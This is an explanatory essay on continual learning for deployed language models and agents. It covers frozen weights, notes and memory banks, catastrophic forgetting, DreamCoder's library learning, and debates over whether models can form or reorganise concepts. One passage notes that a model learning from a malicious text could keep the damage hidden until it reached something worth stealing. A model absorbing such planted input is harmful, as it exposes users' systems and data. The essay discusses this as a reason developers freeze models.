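# Continual learning in deployed AI systems: models that reorganise their own concepts from experience

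## What does it mean for a deployed AI to keep learning?

Continual learning is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep gaining knowledge and skills throughout its working life without losing what it learned before. People learn this way all the time, but most commercial AI systems do not. A company trains a model, then sells access to a fixed copy that does not change with use. In October 2026, *The sleep framework*, from Google Research, still described language models after release as "largely static".

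Researchers have studied continual learning since the late 1980s, at first in neural networks with a few dozen units. It has since become a problem for AI agents, which use a language model to carry out long pieces of work and start each new job with no memory of the last. Such an agent could learn single facts from its experience, such as the name of a new software library, or go as far as reorganising the concepts it uses to handle everything else.

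### From random numbers to a frozen model

A large language model is a neural network, made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. The weights store what the model has learned, and they start out random. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm calculates and makes the small change to each weight that would have reduced the error.

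The resulting network has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, but it only continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer trains it on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning to strengthen behaviour that human raters or an automatic check score highly.

The model is then released. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and notes that the freezing step is easy to miss. After that step, the weights don't change, even when a user tells a chatbot that it did well, an example from *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer by the AI news outlet Transformer.

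Nothing in the mathematics prevents a deployed model from continuing to learn. Goedecke points out in *What's so hard about continuous learning?* that a developer could keep training the model on users' conversations, using the post-training process it already has. Goedecke argues that developers hold back because training needs constant supervision by people who can abandon a failed direction or rescue a stuck run, and a model left to train on whatever came in would probably get worse. There is informal evidence for this. Around 2023, many programmers expected to train models on their own companies' code, but the practice was largely abandoned because the models did not come to understand the code. Automatic training is unlikely to do better than these deliberate efforts.

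Developers have other reasons to freeze a deployed model. A malicious text can already mislead a model for a session, but if the model learned from it, the damage could go unnoticed until the model gained access to something worth stealing. A customer whose model had spent six months learning the company's systems might lose all that learning when switching to a newer model. A frozen model also suits testing, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explains, because a government institute examines the same model that the developer releases, and the results hold until the next version.

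### Where a lesson goes when the session ends

A frozen model can still learn temporarily from its context window, the text it can read at once when it produces its next word. Instructions, examples or corrections placed there can make the model better at a task without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning, and OpenAI demonstrated it with GPT-3 in 2020. Some models have context windows of one or two million tokens, and two million tokens is about 25 novels by Transformer's estimate.

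An agent adds a scaffold to the model. The scaffold is an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly, runs the tools specified in the model's output (such as a file editor or web browser), and puts the results back into the context window. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* uses AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's comparison of the model to a computer's processor and the context window to its working memory.

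Suppose a coding agent is repairing a payments program, and the program's tests fail. After an hour of false leads, the agent finds that a local database has to be started before the tests will run. The error messages, the wrong guesses and the answer are now text in the context window. The model rereads that text each time it produces its next step, so for the rest of the afternoon the agent starts the database before it runs the tests.

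The agent can lose the lesson in two ways. If a long job fills the window, the scaffold replaces the older text with a summary, which may leave out the database. If the job ends first, the scaffold discards the text. The next morning it opens a fresh window for a new task and calls a model whose weights haven't changed. The tests fail, and the agent spends another hour on the same false leads.

Companies work around this by giving the model notes. Chat products summarise past conversations into a profile and insert it at the start of each new conversation, and coding agents reload an instruction file every session. A line about the database in that file would save the hour, if a person or a program had added it.

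### What counts as continual learning

*Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* (Subramani, Arike and colleagues, 2026) defines continual learning for agents as well as bare models. An agent is a continual learner if it "undergoes persistent updates during deployment". A persistent update is a change to the system that outlasts the session, and deployment is the period when people use the system for real work. Whether an agent meets this definition is more or less a yes-or-no matter.

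A continual learner is more or less effective depending on whether it updates constantly, learns useful knowledge and abilities efficiently, and avoids catastrophically forgetting the ones it had. The coding agent would be updating constantly if it learned something from every session rather than once a quarter. It would be learning efficiently if one bad hour with the database taught it what ordinary training might need thousands of examples to teach. It should also not get worse at Python or French as a result. Forgetting here means that a later update has overwritten an earlier ability, which is different from failing to persist, as when an update is lost because the context window is wiped. An agent could get a little rusty, as people do, and still be an effective continual learner.

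Subramani and colleagues list five parts of an agent where an update can persist. The lesson about the database could go into any of them.

- Weights. The developer trains the model on the session, and afterwards it starts the database without any reminder.
- Context window. The scaffold never clears the text, or carries it over from one job to the next. This counts as continual learning for as long as the text survives, so it is a weaker form than a change to the weights that lasts indefinitely.
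- Memory bank. The agent files the lesson in a store outside the model, as a sentence or as a saved pattern of the network's internal activity, and the scaffold fetches it when a similar job comes up.
- Scaffold. Someone, possibly the agent itself, rewrites the surrounding program so that it starts the database before every test run. The model need not know.
- Tools. The agent writes a small script that starts the database and then runs the tests, and keeps it for later use.

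By this standard, coding agents that maintain their own instruction files are already continual learners, though weak ones. But Goedecke refuses to count notes as learning, and compares them to the tattoos that the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories, uses as reminders. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also reserves the term for changes to the weights, because looking something up leaves the model itself unchanged. The disagreement is partly about words, but also about whether a model can use a note it reads as fully as something it has learned. A definition cannot settle that question, though the wider definition at least leaves it open to evidence.

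A company's regular release of retrained models does not meet the definition, because each model stays fixed for as long as it is in use. In the blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, nathom imagines Anthropic adding successful sessions from its coding agent to the next model's training data and releasing a new model every month. Users' experience would then shape the weights, and the product might become very strong, but no model would have learned anything while in use. The agent with the database problem would keep failing until engineers had selected its session, then trained, tested and shipped a successor, and the selection might leave out the lesson. Goedecke, who guesses that OpenAI already trains continuously in the background and takes new versions from that process, is willing to call this continuous learning in one sense, though it gives no user a model that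 gets better at that user's own code. The difference between regular retraining and continual learning is one of degree, since a company that retrained on live use every few hours and swapped in the new weights without a fresh round of tests would be running a continual learner.

### Why new learning can erase old

The oldest difficulty in the field is that changing a network's weights to learn something new can erase what it learned before. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add. They first trained it on the 17 sums that involve a one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it got them all right, then trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. Within five rounds of the new training, its score on the ones had dropped from 100% to 20%. Five rounds later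 it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of the old sums right.

People forget more gradually than neural networks do. In a 1959 experiment, Barnes and Underwood had volunteers learn to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal") and then learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The volunteers forgot the old pairs gradually. This contrast is why forgetting in networks is called catastrophic forgetting.

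A model with two weights is enough to show the mechanism. Let it compute

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

with both weights at zero. Task A asks for an output of 2 when the input is (1, 1). Training raises both weights equally and stops at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1. Task B asks for an output of 0 when the input is (1, 0). Only w₁ affects that output, so training lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ alone. The model now gets B right, and on A it answers 1. A setting that solves both tasks does exist, at w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2, but nothing in task B pushes w₂ upward. Training that alternates between the tasks finds it.

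The trouble comes from sharing. One set of weights serves every task, and French stresses that the same sharing lets a network generalise to cases it has never seen. Several early remedies therefore kept the network's internal patterns for different inputs apart, so that new training touched fewer of the old weights. They reduced forgetting, and the networks generalised less well. Researchers call the underlying tension the stability–plasticity problem: a system has to stay open to new input without letting it wreck what is there. (Plasticity can also fail by itself, when a network after long training loses its ability to learn anything new.)

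A network can stop giving correct answers and still retain the knowledge behind them. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network often relearned very quickly what it had apparently forgotten, though later researchers found cases where the loss went deeper. In more recent studies, reviewed in the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, the damage is concentrated in a network's last layers, which turn internal patterns into answers, while earlier layers keep much of the old information.

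### Fast memory and slow memory

In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that brains avoid overwriting old knowledge by learning at two speeds. They started from the clinical finding that damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, disrupts recent memories but spares old ones. In their account, the hippocampus stores an experience at once and later reinstates it repeatedly in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, where each replay changes the connections a little. An old memory is the sum of many such changes. Because the replayed experiences arrive mixed with others, the neocortex learns like the two-weight model that alternates between its tasks. The hippocampus can learn quickly because it stores its memories in patterns that overlap little.

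Some animal evidence suggests the same thing. French describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after a signal, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They adjusted back to 40 seconds no faster than they had adjusted to 8, as if they had forgotten their first training. Rats that had learned both intervals concurrently could later switch quickly between them. French offers catastrophic forgetting as one reasonable interpretation of the first result, though a timing experiment alone can't confirm it.

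The theory has long influenced machine learning. It underlies replay, the practice of mixing stored or regenerated old examples into new training, and language-model researchers have taken it up again. *Learning, Fast and Slow* treats the weights as the slow learner and the context as the fast one. The method in Google Research's post gives the model an offline "sleep" in which recent material moves into slower weights. Transformer argues that today's models cannot learn continually because they have no equivalent of the hippocampus. A memory bank arguably fills part of that role already, since it stores single episodes quickly and keeps them separate. On that view, a frozen model lacks the other half of the theory, the slow transfer of stored material into the weights.

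### From sorted digits to agents at work

For most of its history the field studied forgetting in a tidy setting. In the notation of Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey of the subject, training data arrive as a sequence of tasks T₁, …, T_K, and each task k has its own data distribution D_k and its own measure of error, the loss L_k. At step k the model trains on D_k, with the earlier data out of reach or available only in part. The aim is to keep the total expected loss on everything so far,

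E[L₁] + E[L₂] + … + E[L_k],

as low as possible, each expectation being taken over that task's own data. Apart from replay, the main remedies restrict the direction of each weight change, penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or give each task a part of the network to itself.

In practice the tasks nearly always involved classifying images. Researchers would split a standard dataset by category, as Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues describe in *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025). A common example is Split-MNIST, which presents the ten handwritten digits a few at a time. *A Neural Network Model of Complementary Learning Systems* (2025) followed the two-speed theory by combining a network that generalises with one that stores distinct patterns, and reached about 90% on this test, close to the best results. A network that sees all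 ten digits together can easily tell them apart, so this result gives an idea of how much harder it is to learn them in sequence, and of how small the test problems were.

Large language models have changed the problem of forgetting, though researchers disagree about how much. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that their training, which has several very different stages, would fail if forgetting were as severe as in the old experiments. It attributes the improvement to size and broad pretraining, because larger networks have room to keep tasks apart and pretrained networks forget less than those trained from scratch. Yet a survey by Hou and colleagues cites an experiment in which larger language models, within a range of one to seven billion weights, forgot more during continued fine-tuning. Another experiment in the survey suggests that part of the measured loss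 is spurious, because the model still has the knowledge and can recover the ability to apply it. Forgetting therefore seems to have become manageable when engineers plan the training and choose the data, but a deployed agent that learned from whatever it encountered would have neither planned training nor chosen data.

Agents also break three assumptions that, according to Hou and colleagues, older work rarely stated: learning happens in a training stage before deployment, what the system learns is stored in its weights, and the updates come from gradient-based training (the small error-reducing steps of pretraining) on data supplied or collected in advance. An agent that writes itself a note during a job meets none of these. Its work also doesn't come divided into tasks. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a robot that pushes boxes whose contents shift their centre of gravity. The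 right push varies continuously from box to box, so there is no point at which one task stops and the next begins. Some forgetting is useful here, because a robot that retained everything it learned equally strongly could not correct its poor early guesses.

The same paper also uses the strategy game *StarCraft II* to discuss what is worth remembering. A player can win in the first minutes by flooding an undefended base with cheap units called zerglings. Good players know this and wall off their entrances, so the attack is rare. A system that stored past games would have hardly any examples of it and little reason to keep them. Human players remember that the attack is possible, and this shapes how they open even games in which no zergling appears.

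## What would it mean for a model to reorganise its own concepts?

The coding agent's lesson about the database is a single fact. An agent could store thousands of facts like it and still handle everything else as before. People sometimes learn in a deeper way, when a new idea changes how they understand things they already knew. Whether a deployed AI system could do the same depends on what its concepts are and what it would take to change them.

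A concept is an internal representation that a system reuses across many situations to predict, infer or act. A program that recognises one photograph of a chair has stored an image. If the same internal pattern also helps it predict that a stool will bear a person's weight, or that someone can move a chair out of a doorway, the program has something closer to the concept of a chair.

### Three grades of learning

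Consider a student who can solve pairs of equations such as

2x + y = 5
x + 3y = 5

by combining them until one unknown drops out. (The answer is x = 2, y = 1.) She also remembers from geometry that a quarter turn anticlockwise about the origin moves the point (x, y) to (−y, x). As far as she knows, the two topics have nothing to do with each other.

In her first lesson on matrices, she learns that a matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and that the table for her equations has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). This is the first grade of learning, which is storing a fact. She can repeat the definition and copy the table, but she can't solve anything she couldn't solve before.

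Some weeks later she learns to treat a matrix as a linear map, a rule that moves the points of the plane in an evenly spaced way and leaves the origin where it is. The columns of the table show where two of the points land: (1, 0) goes to (2, 1), and (0, 1) goes to (1, 3). Every other destination follows from those two, because the point (x, y) has to go to

x·(2, 1) + y·(1, 3) = (2x + y, x + 3y).

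She has now gained a new concept, which is the second grade of learning. Given a table she has never seen, she can work out whether it stretches, flips or slants the plane. But she can gain this concept without changing how she understands what she already knew, and many students pass exams without making that change.

The third grade, reorganising old concepts around a new one, begins when she goes back to the equations. Solving them means finding the point that the map sends to (5, 5). She had also learned, as an awkward exception, that some pairs of equations have no solution, such as x + 2y = 3 and 2x + 4y = 7. Now she can see why. The columns of this pair's table, (1, 2) and (2, 4), lie along a single line, so the map squashes the whole plane onto that line, and (3, 7) isn't on it. If the 7 is changed to a 6, the target is on the line and there are infinitely many solutions, a case she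 had learned as a separate exception.

The quarter turn is a linear map as well, with columns (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Turning by an angle a and then by an angle b is the same as turning by a + b, and multiplying the two tables gives

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,

a formula she had once memorised for a trigonometry test. One idea now covers a procedure, two exceptions and a formula. Programmers use the word refactoring for rewriting code so that it does the same job with better-organised parts. Concept refactoring is the equivalent for concepts: reorganising them so that fewer, more general ones cover both old and new cases.

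A tester could look for this third kind of learning by checking whether the student improves on old problems that nobody has taught her again. Storing a fact would not have that effect, and neither would learning a concept that stayed separate from her other concepts. Catastrophic forgetting also changes old knowledge as a side effect of new learning, but it makes the old answers wrong.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes makes a related distinction between acquiring information and acquiring knowledge. A system acquires information when it keeps track of what is going on, and knowledge when it gains new ways of understanding the world and acting in it. One of his main examples of acquiring knowledge is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that starts with random weights and becomes an expert by playing against itself. Byrnes thinks much of the discussion of continual learning is about losing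 track of information, which makes longer context windows and better notes look sufficient. In the matrix example, the definition is information, while the linear map becomes knowledge once the student can use it. A student who adds linear maps to the ideas she already has and one who rebuilds her algebra around them have both acquired knowledge, so the distinction does not separate them. A dispute about language models concerns this further step of rebuilding.

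### Are a language model's concepts fixed?

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), the AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debated how soon AI would reach general intelligence, and much of their argument was about concepts. Benson-Tilsen says that language models have "fixed, partial concepts with fixed, partial understanding". He thinks a model can, up to a point, combine its concepts in new ways and draw new conclusions from them, but the concepts won't grow and the model won't reshape them to fit a new context. As a result, he argues, a trained model cannot recognise or use some new analogies, including many that people could easily grasp.

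Benson-Tilsen adds that more of the current kind of training would not change this. It gives a model more partial concepts, mostly ones already in the data, and needs a great many examples. Even a model that trained continually, with methods and an architecture like today's, would lack the human ability to pick up analogies and create concepts quickly, and to rework old concepts. If this is right, continual learning by existing methods would give a model more concepts but leave them organised much as before.

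According to Benson-Tilsen, children work out the concept of a chair largely on their own and then attach the word to it, whereas a language model mostly copies the concept from people who already have it. The model's training text also leaves out most of the work of discovery. A mathematician publishes a proof without the false starts and discarded combinations of ideas that led to it, so a model trained on the proof sees little of the process it would need to imitate.

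Demski asked why continued training would not help. Benson-Tilsen declined to give a full answer and pointed to remembered episodes of hard, creative thinking, which other people would have to compare with their own. That makes the claim difficult to assess. It combines a fair observation about the models of the time with an experimentally untested expectation about how minds work.

Demski accepted much of this, agreeing that a model's capacity to learn is quite limited once training is over, and that it will learn less from context than training could teach it. But Demski expected context windows to lengthen and developers to train models to do more of the conceptual work in their written reasoning. Demski's main example was theorem-proving. A model can improve for a while by learning more tactics, but at some point it can only get better by inventing new abstractions for the problem in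 front of it. Training that rewards correct proofs would then also reward inventing abstractions.

Demski also doubted that the weakness was built into the networks. If they couldn't represent concepts as people do, they would have to memorise many cases where a person needs one generalisation, and they could never learn language from a human-sized amount of text. Demski once held this view, but gave it up because of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. Entrants reached the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Benson-Tilsen objected that this is much worse than current models, and Demski replied that the budgets were small, so a larger effort might do much better. The result weakens the claim that these networks must need large amounts of data, but a model can write at GPT-2's level without most of the abilities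 in dispute.

They also disagreed about an experiment in which a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write out the function's code. Demski saw this as a small sign of creativity, since the code appeared nowhere in the training data. Benson-Tilsen thought the model had only attached a new label to ideas it already had. For example, a model that works out that a function multiplies a number by three and adds two has learned something new, but it hasn't had to change what it knew about multiplication or addition.

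Demski worried that critics would keep redefining creativity as whatever AI could not yet do, and asked for concrete predictions. Benson-Tilsen had already suggested a test in the comments on an earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. An experimenter would remove everything about angular momentum from a model's training data, leave in momentum and rotation, and see whether the model could answer questions about angular momentum given a few examples. Learning to sort objects by whether they were red and smaller than a microwave would not be impressive, because that category only combines two the model already has.

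One commenter expected a strong reasoning model to pass the angular momentum test by noticing that the same quantity recurred across different problems. Benson-Tilsen later called the example confused. Physicists had studied angular momentum in detail well before mathematicians developed the cross product, which now defines it, so it was unclear whether the experimenter should delete the cross product too. Most concepts are spread through intellectual history in this way, which makes it hard to prove that a model has invented one. Benson-Tilsen has also conceded that models may form some new concepts in an impoverished way, but would still be surprised if they produced many that people found as useful as human concepts.

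At the end of the dialogue, Demski divided creativity into three questions. The first was whether models can combine learned concepts in useful new ways. Demski thought they already could to a limited extent, and expected larger models to do it better. The second was whether they can form new concepts while getting to know an unfamiliar subject. Demski was less sure of this, and thought it would take deliberate innovation more than size. The third was whether models ever truly innovate, which Demski found hard to judge because almost any innovation can look obvious afterwards. Demski made a reasonable case that models will combine concepts better and may learn to form new ones, but said little about refactoring, meaning whether a new concept would change the old ones.

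### Harder proofs, and perhaps new concepts

Benson-Tilsen predicted that over the next few years language models probably would not independently come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of the day with 1/300 of the training data. At that time, Demski could still describe models that explained category theory well and then made basic mistakes on any question unlike those in a textbook.

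AI has helped solve hundreds of long-standing open problems in mathematics since September 2026, according to *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), in the Hindustan Times. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude, Anthropic's model.

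It is not yet clear whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains new concepts. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. But an AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many familiar ideas. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told the Hindustan Times that people had toyed with these ideas without putting them together. At first glance, Keating thought the full Riemann proof was completely different from the earlier one.

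The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, which makes its ideas hard to extract. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, which Alpöge admits to not fully understanding.

These results count against part of Benson-Tilsen's view. In mathematics, at least, it is no longer plausible that a model's concepts become inadequate well below the limit of human ability. The claim about reforging is harder to test with proofs, because even a very difficult one might need only an exceptionally good combination of existing concepts. If a proof does contain a new concept, that concept is stored in a file, and helping to write the proof doesn't change a frozen model.

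### A program that rewrites its own solutions

At least one AI system, DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), has reorganised its concepts as it gained experience, although those concepts were pieces of computer code. DreamCoder learns by writing short programs. For example, it might be given a few lists of numbers, each with its sorted version, and have to find a program that sorts them. It builds its programs from a library of routines, which is very basic at first.

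DreamCoder repeats three phases. In the "wake" phase, it searches for programs that solve its current tasks. In the first of two "sleep" phases, abstraction, it rewrites those solutions to find shared pieces and adds the most useful ones to its library of routines. In the second, dreaming, it trains a neural network to predict which routines a given task will need, so that the next search goes faster. Half of the training examples are tasks DreamCoder has already solved, and the rest are problems it generates by combining library routines at random.

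The objective can be written compactly. Let x be a task, ρ a program and L the library. P[x|ρ] is the probability that the program produces the task's data, which for an exact task like sorting is 1 if the program is right and 0 if it is wrong. P[ρ|L] is the probability of the program given the library, and is higher for programs that are short when written with the library's routines. In the wake phase, DreamCoder looks for the program that maximises

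P[x|ρ] · P[ρ|L].

In the abstraction phase, it looks for the library that minimises

−log P[L] + Σₓ min ( −log P[x|ρ] − log P[ρ|L] ),

where the minimum for each task is over rewritten versions of the solution it has already found. The negative logarithm converts a probability into a length, with less probable things taking longer to describe. The first term is therefore the length of the library, and the sum is the length of all the old solutions after DreamCoder has rewritten them as well as it can with that library. It can't cheat by shortening a program until it stops working, because a wrong answer has probability 0 and so an infinite length. Choosing the shortest total description in this way is known as the minimum description length principle.

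The rewriting lets DreamCoder find similarities that are not visible in the original code. In one example from Ellis and colleagues, it had solved two tasks, doubling every number in a list and subtracting one from every number. It had only very basic routines, so its programs were correct but clumsy. DreamCoder could represent the roughly 10¹⁴ ways to rewrite them in a compact structure that took minutes to calculate. Some of the rewritten versions shared a piece that applied any given operation to each item of a list, a common routine that programmers call "map". DreamCoder added it to the library, which shortened both old solutions and made harder problems feasible to solve.

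### When a shared routine pays for itself

A simplified example shows why DreamCoder keeps some routines and not others. Suppose three 20-token programs, 60 tokens in total, each contain the same 10-token fragment. If DreamCoder moves the fragment to the library, the definition takes 10 tokens, and a one-token call replaces the fragment in each program. Each program is now 11 tokens long, so the definition and programs total 10 + 3 × 11 = 43 tokens. With only one program, the same change would increase the total from 20 to 21.

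| Programs sharing the fragment | Total before | Total after | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 21 | −1 |
| 2 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| 3 | 60 | 43 | 17 |
| 10 | 200 | 120 | 80 |

With n programs the saving is 9n − 10. Real systems have further overhead. *ReLay* (2026), which applies the same principle to programs that lay out analog computer chips, also subtracts two tokens for every program that imports a routine, which would reduce the saving for three programs from 17 tokens to 11. It accepts a routine only if at least three programs from three independent design groups use it, so that the library reflects shared practice.

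Shorter programs are also much easier to find. Ellis and colleagues note that the difficulty of the search is roughly the number of plausible routines at each step, raised to the power of the program's length. With 10 routines to choose from, there are 10²⁰ possible programs of 20 tokens. Adding the shared fragment as an 11th routine shortens the program to 11 tokens, which leaves 11¹¹, or about 3 × 10¹¹, possibilities. The search is over 300 million times smaller, even though there is one more option at each step.

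On a set of text-editing problems, learning raised the share that DreamCoder solved within ten minutes from 3.7% to 79.6%. On lists of numbers, it learned a routine for filtering a list, used that routine to build one for finding the largest number, used the second routine to find the nth largest, and finally sorted whole lists. Its sorting program needed five function calls, compared with 32 for the same program written using only the original routines. Finding that longer version by brute-force search would have taken more than 10⁷² years.

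Ellis and colleagues also tested versions that saved whole solutions as new routines without looking for shared parts, which is close to storing facts. The full system solved more new problems than these versions and every other method they tried, in every domain they compared.

The physics experiment most resembles the student's return to her equations. DreamCoder started with arithmetic and general list-handling routines, and had to learn 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples. After eight cycles it had learned 93% of them. It had first built basic vector operations, then a general inverse-square law that covered both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. Ellis and colleagues call this a "change of basis", from a language of lists to a language of physics.

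*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) applies the idea to collections of ordinary software, but adjusts the objective. It measures simplicity by how probable the code is under a reference distribution rather than by its length, because the shortest code can be unnatural or hard to extend. It also uses tests to check that the rewritten programs still work.

The arithmetic implies that reorganisation helps a continual learner only once it has accumulated experience. A system that has met one case does better to store it as it is, and to look for a general routine after it has met several. The two-speed theory of memory describes roughly the same order. An agent that loses everything at the end of each session is always in the first row of the table, because it never has two solutions to compare, however many times it solves the same kind of problem.

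People may not always wait, though. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) notes that current methods choose the routines that best compress past programs, and tests whether people choose with future problems in mind. In the example, someone who expected a second program would name the fragment the first time, losing one token for a likely gain of eight. But a newly deployed agent would need some basis for such a forecast, and the obvious one is experience of similar work.

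### Why a neural network is harder to refactor

DreamCoder can replace a fragment of a program with a function call, then run the result to check that nothing has changed. A neural network's concepts can't be separated this cleanly, because they share one set of weights and changing one can spoil others. Programming languages have rules for rewriting code without changing what it does, but engineers have no comparable general method for simplifying a network's representations while keeping its answers the same.

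It is also harder to tell whether a network has become simpler. When DreamCoder finds a good routine, its library and programs get shorter overall, but a network has the same number of weights whether it has memorised a thousand cases or found the rule behind them. Developers would need another measure of simplicity, and a way to simplify the network without damaging what already worked.

Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that they chose problems with crisp symbolic solutions, and that much real-world data is far messier. They expected that common sense and natural language would need much more innovation. The search took a lot of computation even on problems like these. In one experiment, DreamCoder started with little more than recursion and a few routines from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp. It rebuilt the standard tools of functional programming, in which map and filter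 are variations on a more general routine called fold. This took about a year of total processor time for 20 introductory exercises.

A neural network guides DreamCoder's search, and the network's representations changed as the library grew. Ellis and colleagues compared how similarly the network represented pairs of problems with how much code their solutions shared. The two measures agreed more closely after learning, and the network came to group problems by more abstract features, perhaps as human experts do. So a network's representations can change to follow a reorganisation that happens outside it. But the 100 to 200 tasks in a typical run were too few to train the network, so DreamCoder had to invent and solve additional problems. This is much easier to do with lists of numbers than with the work of a deployed agent.

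## Can a model with frozen weights learn new concepts from what it reads and writes?

DreamCoder retrained its neural network in every cycle. A deployed language model isn't retrained as it works, so it would have to get any new concept from text, either the documents people give it or the words it writes for itself. In March 2026 Steven Byrnes argued that a model can't learn a large body of new ideas this way, however long context windows become. Several of his readers disagreed. AI models have since done a great deal of original mathematics, in the autumn, which makes the dispute a little easier to judge.

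### A textbook for an unknown subject

Byrnes imagines a developer who trains a language model on data that contains no linear algebra and nothing derived from it. The developer then puts linear algebra textbooks into the context window and asks tricky questions that the books don't directly answer. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail to answer them and couldn't develop the subject further.

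He thinks the concepts are difficult to learn because they all depend on each other. A textbook might define an eigenvector as a vector that a matrix stretches or shrinks but keeps on the same line. That definition only helps a reader who already knows what a matrix does to a vector, because otherwise it explains one meaningless word with another. The student who went back to her equations had the same problem at first, but she had weeks to work on it, and her brain changed as she learned.

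A language model produces each token in a forward pass, one trip through its layers from first to last. GPT-3 had 96 layers. Each layer refines the numbers that the previous layer calculated for each token, partly by drawing on earlier tokens. Information only moves towards later layers. If the seventh layer computes the meaning of "matrix" at the twelfth token, the fourth layer can't use that result, even sixty tokens later.

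This limits how many new ideas the model can build on one another. If it takes k layers to work out a new concept, and each concept depends on the one before, a network with L layers can get through at most

L / k

of them in a pass. With 96 layers and 12 layers per concept (the 12 is just an example), that would be eight. The layers can work on many tokens at once, but this doesn't help with a chain, because no part of the network can make progress on eigenvectors until another part has dealt with matrix multiplication. Concepts from the training data are much cheaper, since the weights already hold them.

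At the end of the pass, the model has added one token to the text, and its weights have not changed. The next pass starts again from the first layer with the longer text.

### Why Byrnes thinks notes would not help

Byrnes argues that the model can't come to understand a new concept by writing down what it has worked out, because its notes are only more textbook material. The textbooks in its context window probably already state that a matrix is a linear map, and if the model couldn't understand this when an author wrote it, it won't understand it in its own words. He thinks that adding the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped create linear algebra in the nineteenth century, would make no difference.

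Byrnes argues that people find their own notes useful because they themselves have changed while writing them. If the student could send her notebook back to herself before the first lesson, her earlier self would still need weeks to learn the material. In another of his examples, capable adults from a century before linear algebra take turns trying to invent it. Each works for an hour, leaves notes for the next person and never returns. Byrnes expects them to fail however many people take part, because nobody can absorb the accumulated ideas and add to them in an hour.

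Byrnes doesn't deny that a model with a scratchpad can in principle calculate anything a computer can, by following the rules of a simple computer step by step. But the model could do this without understanding what the computer was doing, and he considers this theoretical ability irrelevant to how real models behave.

### The case for learning in context

In the most detailed reply, a commenter agreed that current models would fail the linear algebra test but thought continued scaling might enable later ones to pass it.

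A model can pass information from its last layers back to its first by writing it down. Suppose the model works out, in the later layers of one pass, that a matrix is a rule for moving points, and then writes a clear explanation over the next few hundred tokens. Later passes can use that explanation from the first layer onward. With L layers, a single pass allows only L sequential steps, but a model that writes T tokens can perform up to T × L. Reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, get much of their ability this way.

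The commenter also pointed to the key-value cache, which stores what each layer has calculated for every token so far, so that later tokens can draw on it. By the full stop at the end of a good explanation of matrices, the early layers may have formed a rich summary of what a matrix is. The model can then use that summary whenever matrices come up, instead of working the idea out again. For the next token, a stored activation of this kind does much the same job as an updated weight.

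Another reader objected that the early layers store only shallow results, because they have done little processing, and that the deeper results in later layers can reach them only through the choice of a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while the model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. The first commenter accepted this description but thought models might manage despite the limit.

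Reinforcement learning could help models with frozen weights learn new concepts from their own writing. If a developer rewards success on long problems, training will favour explanations that the model's early layers can absorb quickly, including analogies that suit only that model. It could also train the model to write several explanations of the same idea and switch when one isn't working. The process might be messy and very inefficient, but people were also inefficient at developing linear algebra, which consists mostly of a handful of important contributions. The commenter added that automating AI research might not require new ideas that build on one another as deeply as those in linear algebra, because existing concepts still allow many easy improvements.

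### Where the two sides part

Byrnes and this commenter agree that a single forward pass has limited depth, and that the models of early 2026 were poor at building on new concepts. They disagree about whether any text could explain eigenvectors, within one pass, to a network that has never been exposed to linear algebra. Byrnes says none could. The commenter finds it plausible that such a text exists for some model in the near future, and that reinforcement learning could teach the model to write it.

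Byrnes's argument is weaker if a model can write each token without rebuilding its whole understanding, which may be the case. To write the next line of a calculation, the model might only need to apply one rule from the notes, then another at the next token. Byrnes would probably call that following rules without understanding them. The difference should show up in questions where none of the written rules applies, and he designed the linear algebra test around such questions.

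### Can a model learn how to learn by watching?

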